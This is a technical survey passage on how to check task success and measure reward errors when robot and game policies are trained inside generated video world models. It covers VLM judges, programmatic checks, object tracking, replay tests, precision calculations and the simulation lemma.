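*RoboJev* takes about 0.26 seconds to judge an attempt on one H100 processor. At that speed, judging 10,000 rollouts takes 43 minutes and costs about $2 in rented computing, not counting video preparation. Leading closed models tend to cost more and respond more slowly, which is one reason Liu and colleagues filter out hopeless episodes first. The filter also takes time. Training with VLMeg took 6.6 hours per task, including 3.1 hours to generate the reference videos, compared with 5.2 hours for training with RoboReward.

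Generating a rollout in a video world model already takes a lot of computation, so one VLM call at the end may add little. Calling the VLM at every step of a 100-step rollout would take 100 times as much computation as a single call, and many of those calls would score frames in which the robot's arm hides the mug.

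## Reading out the state and checking success with code

In a generated world, a programmatic check runs code on a readout of the state, such as a mug's position or a character's health. The code always returns the same result for the same input, whereas a vision-language model's judgment of a video may change when someone rewords the task. If the programmatic score is wrong, a developer can inspect the recorded values to find out whether the readout or the code was at fault.

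If no simulator stores the world's state, a success check has to get it from text and colours on the screen, object-tracking software, the world model's internal codes or a record kept alongside the video.

### Reading the screen

Outside programs can rarely read a commercial game's state, so Google DeepMind wrote checks for SIMA 2 that use only the screen and the agent's key presses and mouse movements. Some checks use optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into text, to find pop-ups and menu entries that signal an event. Others test the colours of pixels or the agent's actions. The team wrote these checks by hand for eight games. They take little compute to run, but they cover only outcomes that appear on the screen or in the agent's actions.

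A check that passes an attempt as soon as the right text appears can reward an agent that opened the right menu by accident. The team therefore began requiring the text to stay on screen for several seconds where the task allowed it, so that the agent had to stop when it had finished. In some tasks, the team also limited how many actions the agent could take after completion.

All eight were ordinary games, in which an engine draws the text. In a generated world, the limit on actions transfers best, because the agent's actions come from a log rather than the world model. However, the count starts at completion, which the check still has to detect in the frames.

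The persistence rule would filter out a word that forms for a few frames and dissolves, but a strict version would also reject a real success if the generated message lost a letter halfway through. A check could instead require a close match to the expected text in, say, 80% of the frames. Neither version would catch text that is stable but wrong.

Genie 4 often generates legible text only when the world description includes it, according to Google DeepMind's product page. A developer could add "campfire built" to the description, but the model might then show the message whether or not the agent had built a campfire.

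Checks that read counters or pixel colours transfer worst from ordinary games to generated worlds. In an ordinary game, a log counter that goes from 3 to 4 shows that the player has collected a log. A generated counter might jump from 3 to 8, or go up by one for no reason. Code can reject the jump because the rules don't allow it, but it can't tell a false increase of one from a real one. A rule that tests the colour of a health bar also fails if the bar drifts a few pixels. It is safer to store such numbers in a program than in the generated image.

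### Tracking objects

Most robot tasks produce no on-screen text, so a check has to locate the objects. A detector draws a box around each object it recognises, and a tracker links the boxes from frame to frame. *StatePlay* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test world models of a Street Fighter game. Its code tracks the player's character and tests whether it moves far enough in the direction the player pressed. The paper's own model passed 92.5% of these tests, while two of the models fine-tuned for comparison passed 40%. A failed test could mean that the character didn't move or that the tracker lost it.

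*PROWBench* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared tracked positions with exact records. A program moves people, vehicles and objects through a scene and logs their positions. Video models then turn the scene into realistic video, guided by a rough rendering of it or by the camera's path. The detector SAM 3 finds the objects in the video, and code compares their boxes with the logged ones by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two equal boxes have an IoU of 0.5 if one is shifted sideways by a third of its width.

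In five-second clips that began from a checked first frame, the best of ten models averaged 0.518. The four models that received the camera's path but not the objects' paths scored between 0.303 and 0.354. In 30-second clips, objects that left the view and came back had an average IoU of 0.053 to 0.131, depending on the model.

These figures mix two kinds of error. The video model may draw a car in the wrong place, where SAM 3 correctly locates it, or SAM 3 may miss a car that is in the right place. Huang and colleagues have a log of where each car should be. Most generated worlds have no such log, so a success check cannot detect that an object has come back in the wrong place.

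### A coded check for the mug

Suppose a fixed camera looks down at the table at an angle and records 15 frames per second. A check for "put the mug on the plate" could use three conditions:

- At least 80% of the lowest quarter of the mug's box lies inside the plate's box.
- The gripper is open.
- Both conditions hold for 15 frames in a row, or one second.

Suppose the mug's box is 60 pixels wide and 80 tall, the plate's is 140 wide and 50 tall, and the mug's box reaches 25 pixels down into the plate's. The lowest quarter of the mug's box, a strip 20 pixels tall, lies entirely inside the plate's box, so the overlap is 100%. If half the mug's base hangs over the side of the plate, the overlap falls to 50% and the frame fails. If the mug stands well behind the plate, its base appears above the plate's box in the image and the overlap is zero. IoU would be a poor measure here because even the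 correct placement scores only about 0.15, since most of the mug rises above the plate's box.

The code counts how many frames in a row pass the check. When the count reaches 15, the robot receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends.

This check can pass even when the mug has vanished. Suppose the robot lowers the mug over the plate and opens the gripper, and the world model then stops drawing the mug. Many trackers keep an object's last box for a while after the detector loses it, because a real object is still there when an arm blocks the view. The mug's last box lies over the plate and the gripper is open, so a second later the check passes, even though the plate is empty.

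Counting every frame without a detected mug as a failure would prevent this, but it would also reject good placements. If the detector misses a visible mug in 5% of frames, independently, it finds the mug in all 15 frames of a window only 46% of the time. Allowing up to two missed frames raises the pass rate to 96%, and a mug that vanishes on release still fails.

A duplicated mug causes a different mistake. The robot may knock the mug over beside the plate while the world model draws a second mug on the plate. If the code uses the mug with the highest detection confidence, it may well pick the upright one and mark the attempt as a success. Counting the mugs in every frame and comparing the count with the number at the start would catch this, unless the robot's arm hides the original. Limiting how far a bounding box can move between two frames would catch a mug that jumps onto the plate.

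Such rules detect events that couldn't happen on a real table, but they don't detect a hallucinated success in which everything moves smoothly. If the generated mug rises with a gripper that missed it, every check still passes because there is only one mug and it moves continuously to the plate.

### Decoding the model's internal codes

Researchers can train a probe, a small model that predicts a fact such as a ball's position from the world model's internal codes instead of from the frames. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) tested probes on two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, using 10,000 frames each from the Atari games Breakout and Pong. The true values came from the game's memory. The accuracy measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

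In Breakout, linear probes reached an R² above 0.99 for the paddle's position and for the score. For the ball's horizontal position, R² was 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, and for its height only 0.58 and 0.57. An R² of 0.58 means the typical error is still about 65% as large as when guessing the average. The ball's height matters most for detecting a lost life, because a player loses a life when the ball falls past the paddle, but the probes decoded it worst. A linear fit to the raw pixels decoded the score equally well, so a probe has little advantage over reading the score from the screen. In Pong, which has a simpler picture, R² for the ball was at least 0.95.

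Training can also make a world model's state easier to read. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) adds the probe's error to the world model's training loss. This made features such as the player's height and speed easier to decode, and at some time steps the model's predictions also drifted less.

Both methods need true state values to train on. Like a reward head, a probe trained on codes of real frames may fail on codes of imagined frames.

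### Worlds that keep a record

Some newer systems maintain explicit state alongside the video. A learned model can predict this state, or a program can compute it from rules.

StatePlay generates a game's frames and predicts its state together, so each can influence the other. Lin and colleagues recorded 10,000 five-second clips along with the timer and both fighters' health and skill meters, which they read from the emulator's memory. The model's predictions of these five values were off by an average of about 5% of their range. That is accurate enough to show who is winning, but a test for exactly zero health could miss a knockout or declare one early. One possible remedy is to check the screen as well. When labelling clips, the team counted a win only if Gemini found the "You Win" message and the opponent's recorded health was zero.

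Predicting the state also made the video follow the rules more often. Two AI judges found the correct outcome in 82.3% and 78.3% of StatePlay's clips, compared with 63.7% and 59.7% for the best model without state prediction. In one of that model's clips, a fighter with no health left kept standing and attacking. Even with StatePlay, about a fifth of the clips showed the wrong outcome, so a correct health value doesn't guarantee a matching picture. Training data is another obstacle. *From Pixels to States* (2026) notes that gameplay recordings with state labels are scarce.

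The alternative is to let a program decide what happens and use the video model only to draw it. In *Programmable World Model* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an AI coding agent writes the rules of a game, and a small engine stores every character's position and health. A success check can then query the engine, as in an ordinary game. To test whether the video matched the engine's state, the team had a vision-language model count the living characters and look for deaths. The count was right in 94% of sampled frames, and the deaths appeared in 98% of cases. Two ordinary video world models scored 41% and 32% on counts, and 8% and 58% on deaths. These two models received the events only as text, so the comparison shows the value of giving a video model detailed state more than it shows any difference in drawing ability.

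A written record can also hold facts that no frame shows. In *State World Models*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) built 50 pairs of cases with the same first image and action but a different hidden fact. A similar example is a chest that should open only if the player has a key. When the prompt contained only the rules, MiniMax-H3, the best of 11 video models, showed the right ending for both cases in 32% of pairs. It reached 64% when the prompt also stated the required ending, and 92% inside the team's full system, in which a program settles the outcome first and then supplies a detailed instruction and a rough 3D preview. *Oneira* (2026) likewise sets each outcome in a table before its video model renders it.

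In Zhang and colleagues' system, a vision-language model proposes updates to the record after each clip, and the program rejects any that break the rules. If the video shows a locked chest opening, the record still lists the chest as locked, along with a rendering error. A reward based on this record wouldn't count the false opening as a success, but the agent would see an open chest and get no reward for it, which would make learning harder.

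Such a record suits invented games, because their written rules define what happens. For a real kitchen, someone would have to write a rule for when a grasp succeeds, and that rule could be wrong. One of the main reasons to learn a world model from video is to avoid writing such rules.

### Ten points for an impossible action

In a text world model, a language model acts as the environment. It receives a command such as "go west" and writes what happens next, sometimes including the score. Code can read that score without error, so these models are a useful test of how much a perfect readout helps.

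*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from the text adventure Detective. In a closet, the agent tried the command "dance". The world model generated a reply that dancing wasn't possible there, followed by a message that the score had gone up by ten points. The agent concluded that amusing actions earn points and next tried "sing", another unsupported action.

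The same language model played both the agent and the world, with different prompts. Gou and colleagues give the case as an illustration and don't estimate how common such errors are. They didn't use the invented points as a reward, but they trained a second model to imitate the agent's decisions, including those that followed a false response. Across five games, the second model kept 57.3% of the benefit of past experience when the agent made two decisions with one simulated response between them. It kept 83.8% when the agent made a single decision without the world model, although the result was reversed in one game.

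A simple rule giving no points for rejected commands would have caught this contradiction. It would be safer still to ignore announced scores and have a program award points for a fixed list of events. Even then, if the world model's output falsely stated that the agent had found a piece of evidence, the program would award the points for it.

### What the code verifies

Google DeepMind describes part of SIMA 2's training as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, because a function tests each result. The name suits an ordinary game because the engine that determines what happened also draws the message on the screen. In a generated world, the same function works from the output of a learned model. It checks whether the readout meets the rule, but not whether the readout matches the frames or whether the frames match what would really have happened.

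An accurate readout of the state is weak evidence that the generated world is right. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four world models on PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Linear probes decoded the state about equally well from all four, with an R² of 0.89 or 0.90, but the success rates of agents planning with them ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. The probes measured whether the models' latent codes contained the current state, while planning also depends on how well the model distinguishes actions that lead towards the goal from those that don't.

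A coded check still takes little compute, gives repeatable results, is easy to inspect, and doesn't depend on how someone words a prompt. But its mistakes are also repeatable, so a policy that once earns a reward for an empty plate can earn it again in the same way. A coded check on generated frames therefore needs measured error rates, like any other success detector, and only measurements from the real environment can show whether the mug would have reached the plate.

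## Testing a success detector on generated frames

A detector's error rate on real videos doesn't show how often it will reward failures inside a world model, because the model may generate a success where the same actions would really fail, or the detector may misread generated frames. Developers can measure both problems before training by taking attempts whose real outcomes they know and replaying the actions in the world model. Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark for world models, notes that training in a world model assumes that the same actions have similar results inside the model and outside it, and that researchers rarely test this directly.

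### Replaying attempts with known outcomes

The test needs recorded attempts from a real robot, or from a physics simulator that stands in for one. Each record contains the camera images, the actions and the outcome. For the mug task, the test has four steps:

1. Run the detector on the original videos.
2. Start the world model from the first image of each attempt, feed it the recorded actions and save the video it generates.
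3. Ask people whether each generated video shows the mug on the plate, without telling them the real outcome or the detector's verdict.
4. Run the detector on the generated videos with the same frames, prompt and threshold as in training.

Each attempt now has a real outcome, a human judgment of the generated video and a result from the detector. If the attempt failed but people see a success in the video, the world model has hallucinated it. If people see a failure but the detector reports a success, the detector has misclassified the video. When the detector reports a success for a failed attempt, the human judgment is needed to tell which error occurred. The alignment measures in World-VLA-Loop don't include that judgment, so they can't distinguish the two errors.

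Running the detector on the original videos provides a baseline. If, for example, it marks 2% of failures as successes in the original videos but 8% in generated videos, where people judge which ones show failures, something about generated frames, such as blur or drifting objects, is probably causing the extra errors. Adding labelled generated frames to the detector's training data might fix them.

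A video in which a mug jumps onto the plate is hard to label, because the last frame shows a success but the whole video shows an event that couldn't happen. It helps to let people answer "success", "failure" or "impossible". Some scorers, such as the Gemini prompt that penalises sudden jumps, are designed to reject impossible videos. Jeon, Ye and colleagues, in *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, likewise give a vision-language model a rubric meant to keep the world model's errors out of the evaluation. If such a scorer marks the jumping mug as a failure, the developer shouldn't count the verdict as a misreading.

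Feeding recorded actions to the world model is called open-loop replay, because the policy doesn't react to the generated frames. During training, however, if a generated mug drifts to the left, the policy reaches to the left, and nobody knows what those new actions would have done in reality. Open-loop replay avoids this problem, but it misses errors that appear only when the policy responds to a faulty frame. Researchers can also run the policy separately in the real and generated environments, but then they can compare only success rates, not individual attempts.

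Chance can affect both the generated video and the real outcome. Many video models generate a different video each time, so replaying each attempt more than once is worthwhile. If a mug set down on the rim would really stay upright six times out of ten, one recorded failure doesn't prove that a generated success is wrong. In a simulator, researchers can find such borderline attempts by rerunning the actions with small variations. On a real robot, they usually have to accept some noise in the outcomes.

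### Precision over 1,000 attempts

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts at the mug task and 100 succeed. When the world model replays them, it shows success for 80 of the 100 successful attempts and for 90 of the 900 failed ones. It therefore shows the right outcome 89% of the time, close to the average visual alignment in World-VLA-Loop.

Even a detector that classifies every generated video correctly would pass 170 attempts, of which only 80 were real successes, for a precision of 47%. The false successes outnumber the true ones because there were nine times as many real failures as real successes.

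Suppose the detector also makes mistakes, passing 90% of the videos that show a success and 5% of those that show a failure. The table gives the expected number of attempts for each combination, so some entries aren't whole numbers.

| Real outcome | Generated video shows | Detector says | Attempts | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | Success | 72 | Correct |
| Success | Success | Failure | 8 | Detector missed a success |
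| Success | Failure | Success | 1 | Two errors cancel out |
| Success | Failure | Failure | 19 | World model lost a success |
| Failure | Success | Success | 81 | Hallucinated success |
| Failure | Success | Failure | 9 | Two errors cancel out |
| Failure | Failure | Success | 40.5 | Detector misread a failure |
| Failure | Failure | Failure | 769.5 | Correct |

The detector passes 194.5 attempts, and 73 of them are real successes, so its precision is 37.5%. If the developer checked its verdicts only against the generated videos, the precision would appear to be 79%, because 153 of the passed attempts show a success on video. The verdict matches the real outcome for 85% of all attempts, but this figure is also misleading because it comes mostly from correctly rejecting the many failures.

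In the table, 81 of the 121.5 false passes are hallucinated successes, so two-thirds of the false rewards start in the world model. The world model is therefore the first thing to fix. Making it perfect while keeping the same detector would raise precision from 37.5% to 67%, whereas a perfect detector with the same world model would raise it only to 47%. If the detector had passed 20% of shown failures, it would have been the larger source of false rewards.

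With the same error rates, precision would be 84% for a policy that succeeds half the time. A test set with equal numbers of successes and failures gives this higher figure even if the policy about to enter training succeeds only 10% of the time. It is safer to measure the error rates separately for real successes and real failures, then calculate precision at the policy's actual success rate.

### What WorldGym measured

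Quevedo and colleagues measured most parts of this test, but not all on the same videos. GPT-4o rarely labeled failures as successes in their simulator and real-robot videos, but they didn't measure the final prompt's false positive rate on generated frames, which is the rate that matters when GPT-4o supplies rewards.

An appendix reports GPT-4o's accuracy on generated videos, using an older prompt that included only the first and last frames. Across four sets of LIBERO tasks, accuracy ranged from 65% to 83% on generated videos and from 59% to 83% on simulator videos. On this evidence, generated frames were no harder to judge. But accuracy doesn't separate missed successes from false passes, and a scorer given only two frames can't detect most of what goes wrong between them.

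The final prompt has its own weakness in a generated world. Because the images have low resolution, it instructs GPT-4o to disregard the identity of specific objects when necessary, so if the task is to put a particular object in a basket, putting any object there counts as a success. The world model sometimes changed one object into another or made an orange disappear, and the first of these faults would not count against an attempt under this prompt. In another generated video, a stove turned red before the gripper had switched it on, so a scorer that checked only for a red stove would pass that attempt.

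People compared 128 generated videos with the originals and judged whether each pair looked the same, but not whether the task had succeeded. Three automatic measures of image similarity correlated with these judgments at only about 0.4, so a low pixel error is a poor substitute for asking a person what the video shows.

The team then ran whole policies in both LIBERO and the world model. The first four rows below are for OpenVLA, an open VLA policy whose attempts supplied part of the world model's training data. For the last three, the team added random noise to the policy and combined the results for all tasks.

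| Policy and tasks | Success rate in LIBERO | Success rate in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| With noise of 0.1, all tasks | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| With noise of 0.2, all tasks | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| With noise of 0.5, all tasks | 0.00 | 0.12 |

The world model's scores were too low for the original policy and too high for the noisy ones, but the ranking within each group was correct.

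The ranking seems to fail when the two groups are combined. OpenVLA's four scores average 0.67 in LIBERO and 0.42 in the world model. With a little noise, the policy scored 0.09 in LIBERO but 0.50 in the world model, higher than without noise. The standard error on the 0.50 is 0.15, so the reversal could be due to chance, but the world model clearly failed to reproduce the large drop in performance that the noise caused in LIBERO. Training a policy on these scores would do little to discourage such noise.

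At the highest noise level, no attempt succeeded in LIBERO, so the 12% that passed in the world model were probably all false positives. Quevedo and colleagues attribute the overestimates to hallucinated successes. Asking people to label the videos that passed would have tested that explanation directly.

The published version, *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), puts more weight on comparisons with real robots. It reports that success rates in the world model correlate strongly with real ones, and that rankings hold across policy versions, sizes and training checkpoints. According to an online summary, Paper Notes' *WorldGym*, the real and generated success rates were 18.5% and 15.5% for the RT-1-X policy, 20.0% and 23.8% for Octo, and 70.6% and 67.4% for OpenVLA.

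These differences are much smaller than in the earlier LIBERO tests, and they go in both directions. The match is looser for individual tasks, where Paper Notes gives a correlation of 0.78. The two sets of results are compatible, because the three policies were ordinary trained policies without added noise. The newer figures suggest that the world model can estimate the average success of such policies well, but they don't show that it would score a policy correctly once training had pushed it towards unfamiliar actions. Still, Sharma and colleagues improved a policy's performance on real robots by training it in this world model, so the errors don't always prevent useful training.

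### Forty replays of eight failures

*Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on generated frames. The system takes a real or imagined attempt, rewinds the world model to an earlier moment and tries different actions from there. A reward model, fine-tuned on labelled robot videos for each task, judges whether each branch succeeds. A false positive would teach the policy that a bad action was better than its alternatives.

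In one of the tasks, a robot must remove wooden blocks from a stacked tower without making it collapse. The team replayed the recorded actions from eight failed real-robot attempts in the world model, five times each. The reward model classified none of the 40 generated videos as successes.

This result is encouraging because it tests the world model and the reward model together. A false reward could have come from a hallucinated success or a misread failure, and neither produced one. But the 40 videos aren't independent tests, because all five replays of an attempt share the same starting images and actions. If a tower falls early and obviously, it will probably fall in every replay, so the last four add little information.

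If a detector gave no false positives on 40 independent failures, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate would be about 7%. With eight independent failures, it would be about 31%. The true limit is between these, depending on how much the replays of each attempt differ. In the example with 1,000 attempts, 13.5% of real failures received a reward, and eight independent failures couldn't rule out a rate that high. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a developer would need 59 independent failures with no false positives, and to show that it is below 1%, they would need 299.

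The test also contains no successful attempts, so a reward model that always output "failure" would have achieved the same score. The policy did improve on the real robot, which makes that case unlikely, but the replay test doesn't measure how many successes the reward model misses. Luo and colleagues also don't report human labels for the 40 videos, so the world model may have generated 40 failures, or it may have generated a few successes that the reward model labeled as failures.

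The world model may also have learned from these attempts before the test, because the team updated it during training with new recordings from the robot. In a similar replay test on tabletop curling, in which a robot slides stones towards a target, the data for these updates included the 64 test episodes. If the eight block episodes were also used for updates, the world model would have been unusually likely to reproduce their outcomes.

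Before the updates, the world model in the curling test moved a stone from the centre of the target, where it had stopped, to the edge. It also brought a second stone into the target while the real stone was still sliding. A reward model that read this video correctly would have given the shot the wrong score. The updated world model avoided both mistakes, and its average pixel error over the 64 episodes fell from 19.5 to 13.0.

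The errors also grew with time. In the block task, average pixel error rose from 6.8 in the first quarter of each video to 11.8 in the last, where the detector usually has to decide. A replay test should therefore run for as long as the rollouts will in training. It should also include actions that the policy tries inside the world model. These actions have to be run on the real robot or in a simulator to find out what they do. Replaying old recordings doesn't test the new actions that Rollback's search favours.

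### Why a correlation of 0.97 can hide a bias

In WoVR+, Jiang and colleagues extended WoVR to robots with several cameras and to longer tasks. They tested whether success in the world model predicted real success, using two policies on each of three tasks. Each policy made 120 attempts on the real robot and 120 in the world model, starting from the same images. Across the six combinations of task and policy, success rates on the robot and in the world model had a correlation of 0.97.

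With 120 attempts on each side, the individual success rates are fairly precise. The correlation is less certain because it comes from only six points. A standard 95% interval would run from about 0.74 to nearly 1 if the points were independent, but they aren't fully independent because each task appears twice. Much of the correlation could come from differences in difficulty between tasks, which are easier for the world model to reproduce than differences between two similar policies.

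A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise together in a straight line, not whether they are equal. Suppose six policies have real success rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and the world model gives them 40%, 45%, 50%, 55%, 60% and 65%. The correlation is 1, but the weakest policy appears four times as successful as it is, so at most a quarter of its generated successes can match real ones.

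This bias would do no harm when choosing the best of six policies, but it would be serious when training the weakest one, because most of the rewarded attempts would be failures. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* makes the same distinction about its own world model. The model's scores correlated at 0.986 with an existing robot evaluation for a subset of policies, but Runway cautions that the study tested how well the model ranks policies, not whether it predicts their absolute success rates.

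Success rates can be equal because errors cancel out across attempts. To find these errors, the developer has to compare individual attempts, as in open-loop replay.

WoVR+ shows the bias in a phone-packaging task with four stages and about 700 control steps. It compares the share of attempts that completed each stage in reality with the share in the world model. When the world model generated the whole task from the start, it increasingly overestimated how many attempts completed the later stages. Its estimates were closer to the real rates when it started each stage from recorded images.

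The team also replayed one recorded sequence of actions, both in full and from the final stage only. Objects drifted and disappeared in the full replay, while starting from the final stage avoided the errors that had built up earlier. This suggests that the world model caused at least part of the overestimate. The reward models may have added to it by misreading the damaged frames, which could be checked by having people judge the same videos. A detector that does well on two-second clips may therefore be unreliable at the end of a 70-second task.

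### Success bias

A world model trained mainly on demonstrations may generate a successful grasp even when the gripper misses. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this tendency success bias in *WorldGuide*. They argue that a latent world model trained only on successful demonstrations predicts codes for failed attempts that are too close to those for successful ones. A reward based on the distance to a successful goal then penalises the failures too little.

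To test a remedy, the team added failures to the world model's training data. Some came from a simulator with noisy controls, misplaced objects or scripted mistakes. Others came from partly trained policies, whose errors were often subtler, such as releasing an object too early. The team then paired successes and failures that looked nearly identical around the moment of the mistake, and trained the model further to predict more distinct codes for them.

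On 12 simulated two-armed tasks, a policy trained without the world model succeeded 80.1% of the time. With a world model trained only on successes, the rate rose to 82.4%, and adding failures to the training data raised it to 83.0%. The paired training raised it to 85.7%. With randomised scenes, the corresponding rates were 80.2%, 81.9%, 83.5% and 86.1%.

Adding failures therefore helped only slightly, by 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points. Learning to separate similar-looking successes and failures helped more. Even in the model that had learned from failures, rewards based on similarity to the goal or on prediction error distinguished successes from failures no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.50. The reward from the paired training reached 0.85.

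Before the paired training, a simple classifier could separate whole successful and failed attempts with an AUROC of 0.81, so the codes contained information about the outcome. However, the distance to the goal reflected that information poorly. Including failures in a world model's data doesn't guarantee that the reward will account for them.

This evidence for success bias is indirect because *WorldGuide* measures how well codes separate outcomes and how well policies perform, not how often a video model turns a failed grasp into a successful one. The near-success experiments in World-VLA-Loop come closer to measuring that. Removing near misses from training made its generated videos show the wrong outcome far more often. Luo and colleagues describe a similar risk in the block task, where a world model fine-tuned on expert data might keep a block upright when it should topple.

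WorldGym gave OpenVLA low scores, so success bias isn't universal. Its world model was trained on OpenVLA's own attempts, but the training data probably included few examples of what follows a badly disturbed action. A single average over the original and noisy policies could look accurate even if the estimate for each policy was wrong.

The attempts chosen for the test therefore matter as much as their number. Suppose the 900 failures in the mug example include 150 near misses and 750 obvious failures, such as a robot that never touches the mug. If the world model shows a success for 60 of the near misses and 30 of the obvious failures, its overall rate of hallucinated success is 10%, but the rate is 40% for near misses and 4% for obvious failures. As the policy improves, it stops making the obvious mistakes and a larger share of its failures are near misses, so the overall rate rises even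 if the world model hasn't changed.

Jiang and colleagues give another reason not to rely on demonstrations. They sampled exploratory actions of the kind a policy tries during training, executed them in a physics simulator and compared the results with their world model's predictions. On the main camera, the LPIPS visual error was 0.206, compared with 0.148 for recorded demonstrations. The two tests used different clips, so the actions may not account for the whole increase. But a replay test that uses only demonstrations checks a detector on the frames its world model generates most accurately.

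## Calculating how simulator errors and reward errors add up

Replay tests measure the world model's and the success detector's error rates separately. A developer also needs to know how far apart a policy's scores in the generated world and the real world can be when both errors accumulate over a whole rollout. The standard tool for this is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 to study efficient exploration.

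### The simulation lemma

The lemma compares one policy's value in two worlds that have the same states and actions but differ in their rewards and in what follows each action. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, state it as

$$|\hat V - V| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P\,V_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

Here *V* is the policy's expected discounted reward in the real environment, and the hat marks the same quantity in the world model. *V*ₘₐₓ, the most a policy could earn, is the largest reward per step divided by 1 − γ. The reward error ε_R is the largest difference between the two rewards over all states and actions.

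The dynamics error ε_P measures how much the world model's next-state probabilities differ from the true ones. Each state and action has a total error, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states, and ε_P is the largest such total. The sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is added, so an ε_P of 0.01 means that the world model misplaces at most 0.5% of the probability in a step.

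The proof, which Lobel and Parr (2024) set out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, looks one step ahead. A policy's value is its next reward plus the discounted value of the state it reaches. The gap between the two worlds at any state therefore has three parts:

- The rewards differ by at most ε_R.
- The next states differ. Values lie between 0 and *V*ₘₐₓ, so moving ε_P/2 of the probability from the best state to the worst changes the average value by at most ε_P*V*ₘₐₓ/2. The discount multiplies this by γ.
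- The two worlds go on differing after that. If *D* is the largest gap at any state, this adds at most γ*D*.

Together these give

$$D \le \epsilon_R + \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma\,\epsilon_P V_{\max} + \gamma D.$$

Subtracting γ*D* from both sides and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of up to 1 on every step, for example while the mug stands on the plate, and both errors are 0.01. The table shows the resulting bounds and a tighter bound that Lobel and Parr derived.

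| Discount γ | Highest possible value | Reward term | Dynamics term | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 33.8 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10 | 4,995 | 5,005 | 835 |

At a discount of 0.9, the two values differ by at most 5.5% of the maximum. With the same errors and a discount of 0.99, the bound rises to half the maximum. The dynamics term grows faster because one wrong transition can make the robot miss every reward that follows, whereas a wrong reward affects only its own step.

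At 0.999 the lemma allows an error of 5,005 on a value that can't exceed 1,000. Lobel and Parr trace this to the way the proof adds up probability. It lets the world model misplace another 0.5% on every step, so after 200 steps it has misplaced all of it, and after 400 steps twice as much as there is. They instead track how much the two worlds' probabilities still overlap. Each step preserves at least 99.5% of the remaining overlap, which leaves 61% after 100 steps and 37% after 200. The overlap never falls below zero, and the bound becomes

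$$|\hat V - V| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_P/2)}$$

for rewards between 0 and 1.

The bound can't be improved without extra assumptions, because there is a case that reaches it exactly. In the mug version of that case, the real mug stays on the plate forever and earns 1 per step, for a value of 100 at a discount of 0.99. In the world model, the mug has a 0.5% chance per step of vanishing for good, and the reward model pays only 0.99 per step while it remains. The value there is 66.2, which is 33.8 too low. If the real mug could slip off and the generated one couldn't, the world model would overvalue the policy by the same amount. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes this result to mean that better guarantees have to come from training simulators differently, not from more careful analysis.

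A policy trained in the world model can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the bound, because the world model may both undervalue the best policy and overvalue the trained one. At a discount of 0.9, twice the bound is about 1.05 out of 10.

### One success score at the end

Many of the robot systems in this field score a rollout once, as a success or a failure. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) derive a bound for this case in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*. They study agents that choose between machine-learning programs without running them, but their proof applies to any chain of *H* steps that ends in a score between 0 and 1:

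$$|\hat q - q| \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{eval}} + \min(1,\; H\epsilon_{\text{sim}})$$

For the mug, *q* is the policy's real success rate and *q̂* is its average score in the world model. ε_eval is the detector's largest error. The simulator error, ε_sim, is the largest share of probability that the world model misplaces in one step, so it corresponds to half of ε_P.

The proof uses a third number, the share of generated rollouts that actually show a success. This share differs from *q̂* by at most ε_eval, since the only source of that difference is the detector misreading generated rollouts. Any difference from *q* comes only from the world model generating rollouts with the wrong probabilities. The model misplaces at most ε_sim of probability per step, so the total after *H* steps is at most *H*ε_sim and can't exceed 1.

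With ε_eval = 0.05 and ε_sim = 0.005, the bound for 50 steps is 0.05 + 50 × 0.005 = 0.30. A policy that scores 70% in the world model could therefore have a real success rate anywhere from 40% to 100%. The bound reaches 1 at 190 steps and is uninformative from there on, because two success rates can't differ by more than 1.

Lobel and Parr's overlap argument also applies here. Replacing *H*ε_sim with 1 − (1 − ε_sim)^*H* lowers the bound to 0.27 for 50 steps and 0.68 for 200. The 200-step bound is no longer vacuous, but it is too loose to show whether a policy works.

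In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts at the mug task, the real success rate was 10%, the generated videos showed a success 17% of the time, and the detector passed 19.45% of the videos. The world model therefore added 7 percentage points to the measured success rate and the detector added 2.45, for a total error of 9.45 points. The world model showed the wrong outcome for 11% of attempts and the detector misread 5.85% of the videos, but many of these mistakes cancelled in the average because some were false successes and others were false failures. An upper bound on the total error has to allow for all the mistakes being of the same kind, so it would be 16.85 points.

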